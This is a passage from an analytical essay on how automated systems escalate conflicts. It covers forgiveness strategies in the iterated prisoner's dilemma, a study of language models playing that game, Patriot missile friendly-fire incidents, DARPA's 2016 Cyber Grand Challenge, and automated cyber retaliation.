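A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. With these payoffs, one time in three is a natural upper limit, because forgiving more often would make a single extra defection profitable. The defection earns the opponent 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the program retaliates in the next round while the opponent goes back to cooperating, the opponent gets 0 instead of 3. When the program forgives one time in three, the opponent's expected loss is two-thirds of 3, which is also 2. Molander likewise found that some unconditional generosity repairs tit for tat without exposing it to exploitation.

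Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested generosity in a simulated population in which rules with higher scores became more common. They began with 99 randomly chosen pairs of *p* and *q*, plus one rule very close to tit for tat. Rules that nearly always defected spread first by exploiting the trusting ones. Tit for tat then removed most of these exploiters, which allowed a generous version that forgave one defection in three to replace it. In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), Grim placed the competing rules on a grid, so that each played only its neighbours, and found that rules forgiving about two defections in three did best.

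People also do well by being patient when moves sometimes go wrong. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* describes experiments in which the successful players did not retaliate for a first defection, as long as the payoffs made cooperation worth sustaining.

### Contrition

A program can also repair its own mistake. Suppose that A defects by accident and detects the error. B retaliates in the next round, but a contrite A keeps cooperating. B then copies A's cooperation, and mutual cooperation resumes after two bad rounds. An exploiter gains nothing from contrition, because a contrite program leaves a defection unanswered only when its own defection provoked it.

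Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these repairs in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using the programs from the second tournament with 1 per cent of moves going wrong. Generosity worked well against programs that had not adapted to errors, and contrition worked well among those that had. They also tested a rule called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good score and switches after a bad one. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) had reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* that Pavlov succeeded in evolutionary simulations. Against an opponent that always defects, however, Pavlov cooperates every other round and is exploited each time.

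Contrition works only if the guilty side knows it made a mistake. A side that launches a missile by accident can usually tell. But if B mistakes a glint of sunlight for a launch and fires back, A has nothing to be contrite about, and B's shot looks unprovoked. Generosity can handle both cases because it does not depend on knowing who erred.

### Language models in the tournament

An experimenter can measure how often a language model forgives, even though nobody wrote a *p* or a *q* into it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports such measurements from seven tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and, in the last one, Anthropic. The models made 31,949 decisions and gave a written explanation for each. They knew the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round. In six of the tournaments, the models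 played against ten standard programs, including tit for tat. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the higher-scoring players gained copies at the expense of the others.

The models differed widely in how often they cooperated with an opponent that had just exploited them. In the last tournament, where each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after any round, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9 per cent. These rates, together with those after other outcomes, suggest that two copies of Claude would take roughly 3 rounds to return to mutual cooperation after one mistaken defection, two copies of GPT-4o mini 12 rounds and two copies of Gemini 49. Matches lasted about nine rounds on average, so two copies of Gemini would usually not return to mutual cooperation before the match ended. These estimates assume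 that each model responded only to the last round, although the models saw a longer history.

Gemini's severity helped it when matches were likely to be short. In one tournament, each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. Gemini cooperated in only 2 per cent of its decisions and grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 per cent of the time and had disappeared by the third phase. In another tournament, a program that chose at random remained throughout. Gemini forgave 11 per cent of exploitative moves there, compared with 3 per cent in a similar tournament where the random program could die out. GPT-4o mini's rate was also higher, at 23 per cent compared with about 16.

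The models sometimes made mistakes of their own. GPT-4o mini once cooperated on the grounds that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had defected in the previous round. Gemini once cooperated because it calculated that a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, when the right figure is 1.33. Both mistakes led to cooperation, but a model that wrongly remembers an attack could just as easily retaliate without cause.

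This is thin evidence about current models. Payne and Alloui-Cros used small models that their makers have long since replaced, ran each condition only once and did not introduce errors into the models' moves. The models also had only two possible moves, whereas in simulated nuclear crises they can choose how far to escalate. Still, models presumably trained on much the same literature about the game forgave at very different rates, so a buyer could not infer a model's rule from its knowledge of tit for tat.

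### From points to weapons

The game is less dangerous than a real clash in one respect, because every defection is the same size. A program can do no more in a round than answer one defection with another, so the gain between two programs like these cannot exceed 1. A weapon can answer one missile with ten. If strictly equal retaliation already turns rare mistakes into lasting conflict, retaliation that exceeds the original attack should make the conflict worse.

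A player that loses a round also comes back just as strong for the next one, whereas a sunken ship cannot reply. Let *w* be the chance that the victim will be able to retaliate. An extra defection still gains 2 points, but the expected loss is now only 3 × w × (1 − f), where *f* is the share of defections the victim forgives. Retaliation therefore deters the defection only if

f ≤ 1 − 2 / (3w)

If *w* is 0.9, the victim can safely forgive about one defection in four. If *w* is two-thirds, it can forgive none, and below that even certain retaliation by a surviving victim does not deter defection. A force that could survive a first strike can therefore overlook an accident more safely than a vulnerable one, which has reason to be strict.

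Forgiving apparent errors can invite exploitation. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) raises the possibility that apparent errors are really ploys, in which a player occasionally defects for the extra points. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament. Somebody entered it in the second and it came 24th, partly because a program called Tester looked for opponents that let a single defection pass and then defected against them every other round, although Tester itself finished only 46th. A navy known to excuse one stray shot may likewise encourage deliberate shots disguised as stray ones.

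The calculations also assume that each mistake is independent of the last, which is unrealistic for weapons. Copies of the same faulty software can make the same mistake together, or repeat it every time the sun is low. Forgiving one attack in three is little help against a rival whose boats misidentify the same fishing fleet each morning. Governments may also score the contest differently. If a navy cares less about its own losses than about losing fewer ships than its rival, tit for tat's record is no reason to adopt it, because it never outscores its opponent in a match.

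Axelrod credited part of tit for tat's success to its clarity, which let opponents learn that they would do better by cooperating. Rivals in a military stand-off have far fewer chances to learn how the other responds. As long as both sides hold fire, a strict retaliator and a forgiving one behave identically, and *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) shows that an observer may be unable to tell certain rules apart until errors have occurred. Even then, a program that forgives each mistake with a probability of one in three has a 4 per cent chance of retaliating after all of its opponent's first eight mistakes, just as a strict retaliator would. At an error rate of 1 per cent, eight mistakes take about 800 rounds. A navy could learn faster by firing on purpose, but the other side would have to decide whether the shot was a test, an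 accident or an attack.

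## Patriot missile batteries that attacked the wrong targets

Automated weapons have attacked the wrong targets in war, mostly on their own side. The best-documented cases involve the Patriot, the US Army's mobile air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These cases show in some detail how such mistakes happen, but they provide little evidence of how rivals would respond to one, because allies do not normally retaliate against each other.

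### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for the US Congress. The radar sends out pulses, and the computer uses the echoes to work out an object's position, speed and direction, which it compares with stored descriptions of different threats. The battery also sends out a coded radio challenge (identification friend or foe, or IFF), which a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. They usually cannot see the object itself, so they are judging the computer's label.

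John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it (a human is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human is "on the loop"). In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

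The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1.7 km a second, so one detected 100 km away arrives in about 60 seconds. If, for illustration, confirming the track takes 15 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 25, the crew has about 20 seconds to decide whether to fire.

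### A rounding error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire at it. GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds to predict where a target would appear next. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply that each tenth came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours the count had reached 3.6 million, so the total error was

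3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After detecting a possible Scud, the radar processed only echoes from a small area around the predicted position, called the range gate. At 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres a second, a missile travels about 575 metres in 0.34 seconds. GAO's table gives 687 metres, which corresponds to a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Either distance was far too great for the gate to still contain the Scud. Israeli data had shown the gate shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours, and the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, after about 20 hours. At that rate, the shift after 100 hours was 250 per cent.

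This was a design error, but a test under the conditions the Army originally specified would probably not have revealed it. The Army had planned to use the Patriot against aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and to move each battery after a few hours. After four hours, the timing error corresponds to only 9 metres for an aircraft at that speed.

The Army also had two weeks' warning. It received the Israeli data on February 11 and released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

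American commanders had also chosen not to attach data recorders to their batteries, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and the Army learned of the fault from their data.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The Army came out of the 1991 war with great confidence in Patriot's automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the known problems with having people supervise automated systems, but could not persuade the Army to be more cautious.

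On the night of March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no answer and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

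The inquiry identified several causes, and for some of them, removing that cause alone might have saved the aircraft. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, and did not warn the pilot and navigator. A second, unencrypted IFF code could have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic.

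The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

After this, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they told batteries to stay in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a new type with its own radar seeker, which searched for the missile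 and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It hit the jet and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The precaution had therefore changed what an ordinary order did. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and blames hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

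### Weapons that reacted to each other

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. A lock means the radar is following one target continuously, which usually comes before a launch. The F-16's pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* quotes a US Central Command spokesman as saying that "all parties involved executed according to their training".

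Each side treated the other as hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery was preparing to fire. It also quoted Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, who thought the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. The response was clearly amplified, since the pilot fired a missile in response to a radar beam that had done no damage. The exchange ended there because the missile disabled the radar. If the battery had detected the missile in time, it would have been right to shoot at it, since this time the anti-radiation missile was real.

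A pilot decided to fire, so this was not a contest between two autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether anyone was supervising the battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic, but Central Command did not mention this in its statement, and the story needs better evidence.

Most such encounters ended peacefully. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on pilots who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. They released decoys, manoeuvred hard and called the controllers in radar aircraft to have the battery break its lock. The call damped the escalation because the pilot and the battery belonged to the same coalition. Two rivals would need an equivalent that works in the time a pilot has before the missile arrives.

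A similar reaction occurred between two American ships in the Persian Gulf on February 25, 1991, the day of the Dhahran attack. Iraqi forces fired on the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

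Both pieces of equipment did what they were designed to do. Chaff looks like a target on radar, and the Phalanx shoots at things that look like incoming missiles. Testing either ship alone would have missed the problem, just as testing one pricing program would have missed the runaway price of the fly book. The Missouri did not fire back. A captain already under missile attack would have had little reason to suspect an accident if a rival's frigate had then fired on the ship.

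### Which failures were the machine's

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Its findings and those of Hawley and the Ministry of Defence are still enough to group the failures roughly.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | No cockpit warning that the transponder had failed | Radar interference produced a false missile track | None established |
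| **Specification** | Description of an anti-radiation missile too broad for Iraq | Making a launcher ready also allowed it to fire | None established |
| **Training** | Patriot crew taught to fire early and trust the computer | Director unaware or forgetful of the automatic mode | Both sides reportedly acted as trained |
| **Identification** | No transponder reply, one code not loaded, poor communications | Interceptor's seeker found an aircraft instead of a missile | Pilot took the radar for an enemy's |

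Fixing the software alone would have left much of the problem in place. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery in the Tornado case had lost every means of identification except the encrypted IFF signal, which then failed too. The Defense Science Board noted that encrypted IFF had already performed poorly in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

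The training failures came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. An Army general described the job of watching the system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right. They lose concentration, their skills fade, and they need time to work out what is happening when something goes wrong.

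The Army had made this worse after 1991 by shortening training and staffing the batteries with less experienced crews, as though automation had made the work easier. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

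In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the aircraft, because the computer had given the crew a wrong label and they had only a minute to act and no independent way to check it. Several critics asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when Iraq had none in the air, but the computer had labelled both targets as missiles, so a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have helped either.

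### How rare errors add up

The Patriots' error rate in 2003 was low when measured per sortie. The batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the region had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft.

The record looks much worse when measured against the number of launches. Only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas that the Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. When real threats are this rare, a substantial share of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false. The Board wrote that the largely automatic procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack, but were poorly suited to conditions in which there were more than 4,000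 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The same arithmetic applies to rival forces that meet often. Suppose that autonomous patrols from two navies have 500 encounters a day, and that one encounter in 10,000 leads to an unintended engagement. In 30 days there are 15,000 encounters, and the chance of at least one such engagement is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^15,000 ≈ 0.78

The chance on any single day is about 5 per cent, so a commander might take a quiet week as proof that the weapons are safe. The table shows how rare the error must be for the month to be safe, and how many error-free trials would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher.

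| Unintended engagements | Chance of at least one in the month | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | 78% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 encounters | 14% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 encounters | 1.5% | 3,000,000 |

No armed force can run that many live trials. The Los Angeles Times reported that before the 2003 war, the Army had tested the new Patriot interceptor only four times under anything like combat conditions. Of seven interceptors, two destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow and four missed or failed to launch. Simulations can supply millions of trials cheaply, but only of situations that someone thought to include. Probably no one would have simulated a false track appearing just after an improvised change to the launch procedure.

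The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but weapons with the same software can fail together. Scharre (2016) calls this danger potentially catastrophic in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. If errors still averaged 1.5 a month but always came in groups of ten, the chance of at least one error in a month would fall from 78 to about 14 per cent. But any month with errors would then have at least ten unintended engagements, which a rival could easily mistake for a planned attack.

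Scharre measures the danger of a weapon by the damage it could do before a person can correct it. Without a human in the loop, the weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. He calls the human a natural fail-safe, but the Tornado shootdown shows that a human may only limit the damage. The Patriot crew fired the first shot, though they could have stopped a second. Scharre also expects better testing and training to reduce failures in complex weapons but not eliminate them, so an accident is inevitable over a long enough period.

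### People also misidentify targets

Defenders of automation can reply that people shoot at the wrong targets too. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) lists several cases. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after failures of command, communication and identification much like those of 2003. In December 2024, the US Navy shot down one of its own aircraft over the Red Sea. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot cases alongside three airliners that air defence crews shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

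The most recent cases are harder to classify. On March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces apparently shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*, it was unclear whether a Kuwaiti pilot or a Patriot battery was responsible. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. Military Reveals Humiliating Twist in F-16 Scare* (Verbalaitis, 2026) reports that Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, but the command's investigation is still open.

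These cases show that human control does not always prevent such accidents. They do not show whether people do better or worse than machines, because nobody has published how many encounters each handled correctly. The comparison is also rather artificial for the Patriot, because people acted on a computer's output.

The other part of the reply is that engineers can correct a machine permanently, while every new crew has to be trained. The clock fault at Dhahran supports this, because once the Army had found it, a software change compensated for it in every battery that received the change. The failures of 2003 were harder to correct. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong, adding checks before a launch and teaching crews to question the computer's labels. But by 2017 training was not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became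 expert. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

Correcting such errors also takes time and can reduce the protection the weapon provides. Patriots shot down the F/A-18 eleven days after the Tornado, and the precaution adopted in between contributed to the second accident. The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get permission first, so the rule effectively stopped the Patriots from doing their job. Iraq, however, had no more missiles for them to stop.

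## The 2016 contest in which machines hacked and defended without people

On August 4, 2016, seven computer systems built by separate teams attacked one another in Las Vegas for more than nine hours with no human help. Unlike the Patriot's mistakes, which mostly harmed allies, these attacks were intended. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, staged the contest as the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, to encourage software that finds and repairs security flaws faster than people can. The organisers recorded every move and released the data, which makes the contest easier to inspect than almost any other fight between independently designed autonomous systems.

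### Rounds and scoring

More than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist's system ran on 64 servers. It had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, use them to attack its rivals and repair its own copies. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recall watching from couches near the stage, with no connection to their machine.

The final ran for 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. Rounds averaged a little under six minutes, based on the final's start and end times. During the day the organisers released 82 small network programs with deliberate flaws, usually keeping about 15 in play at once. Every system received identical copies and had to keep them running. In each round it could submit repaired versions of its own copies and attacks on its rivals' copies.

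The systems never touched each other directly, because the organisers ran the attacks and installed the repairs. A repaired program went offline for one round, during which the rivals could download it and look for remaining flaws. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who helped design the scoring, explain that this imitated the real cost of taking a service down. For each program in each round, a system earned

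score = 100 × availability × security × attack

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair broke the program or made it slower or larger. Security was 2 if no rival attacked the program successfully in that round, and 1 otherwise. Attack was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the system attacked successfully. A perfect round was worth 400 points. A system that did nothing earned 200, or 100 if a rival attacked it successfully. Because the terms multiply, a repair that broke a program also eliminated any points for attacking rivals' copies of it.

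### The winner stopped working halfway through

Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. The table combines round-by-round scores from *the only winning move* (2016), an independent analysis of DARPA's data, with counts of successful attacks from *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) by Team Shellphish, which built the third-placed system, Mechanical Phish.

| System | Final score | Score in the last 46 rounds | Programs it attacked successfully | Own programs that rivals attacked successfully |
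|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 125,028 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 126,566 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 122,908 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 123,163 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 122,682 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 123,012 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 113,020 | 6 | 17 |
| Doing nothing (estimate) | 258,500 | 125,300 | 0 | 20 |

Mayhem made its last successful attack in round 49, when it led Xandra by 9,544 points. It had fallen behind in receiving the game's data and was offline for most of the second half. Over the remaining 46 rounds it earned almost exactly what an idle system would have, yet Xandra closed the gap by only about 1,500 points, and the other five systems fell further behind.

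A system that did nothing all day would have come third. Team Shellphish's own estimate, 255,678 points, also puts it third. This figure is lower because the team assumed that once an attack on a program had worked against anyone, it would keep working against the idle system for as long as the program stayed in play. Both estimates could still be too high. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already repaired the program, and those would have succeeded against the idle system. Team Shellphish doubts that there were many, since Mayhem repaired only ten programs.

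Doing nothing succeeded partly because the machines were immature. DARPA had arranged for the winner, Mayhem, to play in that weekend's human hacking tournament, where it finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points to the winning team's 113,555. Its builder, David Brumley, gives these scores in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) and notes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

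### Repairs that did more harm than attacks

Mechanical Phish attacked more programs than any other system and had the fewest of its own programs successfully attacked. It lost because it repaired almost all of them, whether or not anyone was attacking them.

Leaving attack points aside, taking a healthy program offline for a repair costs 200 points. Each round of successful attack costs 100. A system that repairs every program immediately pays 200 points for each. A system that waits pays nothing for a program that nobody attacks, and 100*d* + 200 for one that it repairs after *d* rounds of attack. If *p* is the chance that a rival finds a working attack, and repairs always succeed, waiting is cheaper on average when

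p × (100d + 200) < 200

Team Shellphish expected *p* to be about 70 per cent, based on the qualifying round and practice sessions. At that rate, waiting is worse even if the repair comes after one round of attack. In the final, the systems found working attacks on 20 of the 82 programs, or 24 per cent. Waiting is then better as long as the repair comes within six rounds. The rule was sensible for the contest its designers expected, so this was a specification error.

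The repairs were also worse than expected. On programs from the qualifying round, fewer than 2 per cent of repairs had broken a program or slowed it unacceptably, so the team stopped testing for such damage. In the final, Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 repairs. A timing fault also made it submit several different repairs for the same program, each of which took the program offline for another round. Team Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to time offline, more than twice the gap between its system and second place.

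Mechanical Phish's worst moment followed a single repair in round 39. The performance scores of all the other programs it had repaired then dropped sharply, although nothing was wrong with them. The system was designed to withdraw any repair whose score fell too low, so it withdrew them all and took the programs offline again. In rounds 40 to 42 it earned 3,808 points, whereas an idle system would have earned 8,700. Price and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one program used so much of the processor that it lowered the scores of healthy programs on the same machine, so the system undid repairs that were working.

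Just before the contest, another team had removed the code that responded to failed repairs, so its system left broken programs in place. Price and colleagues conclude that the best policy was to repair a program only after a successful attack on it. This policy was hard to follow because a crash or a burst of strange traffic did not reliably show that an attack had succeeded. When Team Shellphish replayed the contest, it found a practical substitute, which was to repair a program only after Mechanical Phish had found its own attack on it, assuming that rivals would soon find one too. With this policy, Mechanical Phish would have scored 271,506 and won.

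Waiting to repair a program carried little penalty, partly because of the contest's rules. A successful attack took away half a program's points for a round and did no lasting damage. A defender who could lose a power station has a much stronger reason to repair early.

### What kept the contest from running away

No exchange of attacks escalated, but the systems did not show restraint. Team Shellphish called its approach "Total War" and attacked as early and as often as it could. The only reason it found to hold back was that a victim might copy the attack. The scoring imposed no penalty for attacking, and some systems launched attacks at random when they had no better option.

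Mechanical Phish attacked at full strength whatever its rivals did, so being attacked could not make it attack harder. The rules also allowed at most ten attempts per round against each rival's copy of a program. The feedback gain was low because the fighting started near its maximum, so the low gain would not be reassuring if the attacks had been missiles.

The contest did better on crisis stability. A successful attack took points from one program but did not disable the system defending it. Every victim could therefore strike back in the next round, and nobody could win by disarming a rival first. The incentive to strike first does exist when weapons can destroy each other or when intruders can shut down an opponent's command network.

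The contest was hard to predict. Team Shellphish misjudged the number of successful attacks by a factor of nearly three. The University of Virginia's *UVA Computer Scientists Win $1 Million in National Cybersecurity Challenge* reports that Xandra found a flaw the organisers had not planted, so even they did not know every flaw in their own programs. Identical programs that nobody had yet repaired received availability scores that differed by up to 1.6 percentage points between systems. Team Shellphish calculates that these chance differences could have changed any place in the ranking except Mayhem's.

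To keep the fight from spreading, DARPA isolated the network and ran the programs on an operating system written for the contest. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by one of the groups behind Xandra, notes that this would have made the systems useless if they had escaped. The organisers also acted as referee throughout, like the exchange that paused the futures market in 2010. They knew who had launched every attack, and they spent days checking the scores before confirming third place.

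Some effects still spread beyond their targets. Mechanical Phish protected its repaired programs with code that froze the tools a rival might use to analyse them, but the code also froze the organisers' display system. Price and colleagues had limited the number of attacks so that nobody could swamp a rival with traffic, but one team found another way for an attack to slow down the victim's other programs. These effects occurred in a closed network with seven known players, and a fight on the internet would expose many more bystanders to them.

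### AI attackers against AI defenders since 2025

DARPA's next contest, which ended in August 2025, used real software, but the teams did not attack each other. *SoK* (2026) describes it as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind, many of them built around large language models. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, writes that teams scored for finding flaws in widely used open-source programs, proving they existed and repairing them correctly. The rules again banned human help. The contest tested repair more realistically than the 2016 final did, but it shows nothing about how rival systems react to each other.

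*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI defenders changed a simulated network while AI attackers were inside it. In earlier test networks, no agents altered the network during an exercise. The paper also cites a study by Balassone and colleagues that found no statistically significant advantage for the attackers in contests where AI systems attacked and defended.

The outcome can depend heavily on the network, so a defender who prepares for the attacker that did best on one network may be preparing for the wrong one on another. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh and Sinha, 2026) tested two types of automated attacker against expert-level automated defenders. One type had learned by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning), and the other used language models to plan and act. In a simulated network of 100 computers, the trained attacker succeeded 81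 per cent of the time and the best language model 50.5 per cent. In a version with 1,010 computers, the trained attacker never succeeded, while a language model specialised in security succeeded 55 per cent of the time.

A test on a static network measures only attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* mentions a system called CAI that has demonstrated complete intrusion campaigns, but this alone does not show how an attacker would fare against a defender that responds.

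These experiments are also of limited use for judging escalation. In most of them, one side attacks and the other only defends, so there is no retaliation that could lead to escalation. In *RvB* (2026), for example, an AI attacker probes a system and an AI defender repairs it over repeated rounds. One owner controls both and can stop whenever the repairs are good enough.

### Striking back automatically

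The systems in the 2016 final could score without knowing who had attacked them, but software that retaliates needs to know. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, described a plan for such software to the journalist James Bamford in *Wired*. The agency's program, code-named MonsterMind, would watch traffic from abroad for signs of an attack and block it on arrival. It could then counterattack the apparent source with no person involved. The public evidence is Snowden's account of a program still in development, which does not show that the agency ever used it.

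Software has to recognise hostile traffic to block an attack, but to hit the right target in return it must also identify the sender, and attackers commonly work through somebody else's computers. Snowden gave the example of an attacker in China who makes an attack appear to come from Russia, so that the American counterattack hits a Russian hospital.

Suppose that country C attacks country A through a hospital's computers in country B, and A's software disables the hospital. If B has the same kind of software, it correctly traces this strike to A and hits back. A has no reason to think it made the first mistake, so it treats B's reply as further aggression. One false attribution is enough to start a fight that neither government chose, and the fight can continue even if both systems identify every later attacker correctly. C, meanwhile, risks very little. Contrition can end a feud in the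 repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it does not help here because A does not know it was at fault.

Software that names the right source of an attack 99 per cent of the time in tests would, at that rate, still strike an innocent party ten times in 1,000 attacks. The error rate could be much higher in practice, because an attacker can study the software's rules and choose an attack that it will misattribute. In a small example of such deception, one team in the 2016 final planted a fake flaw in most of its repaired programs, and several rival systems wasted attacks on it.

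The case for automatic retaliation is that a counter-attack might disable the source or deter the next attempt, whereas a block leaves the attacker free to try again. But neither aim usually requires a reply within milliseconds. If the block holds, investigators can spend days tracing the attack before anyone decides how to respond. Automatic blocking makes mistakes too. eWeek's *DARPA Contest Aims to Create Self-Defending Networks* quotes a security specialist who expected customers to be far angrier about losing their internet access than about a missed flaw. But an operator can restore a connection blocked by mistake, and its owner is unlikely to have retaliated in the meantime.

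## Wargames in which people command autonomous forces

In a confrontation between states, people would still decide where to send autonomous weapons, how much freedom to give them and what to do after a loss, whereas the teams in the 2016 hacking contest had nothing left to decide once it began. Researchers study such decisions with wargames, in which players act as officials or commanders in an invented crisis.

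### RAND's game

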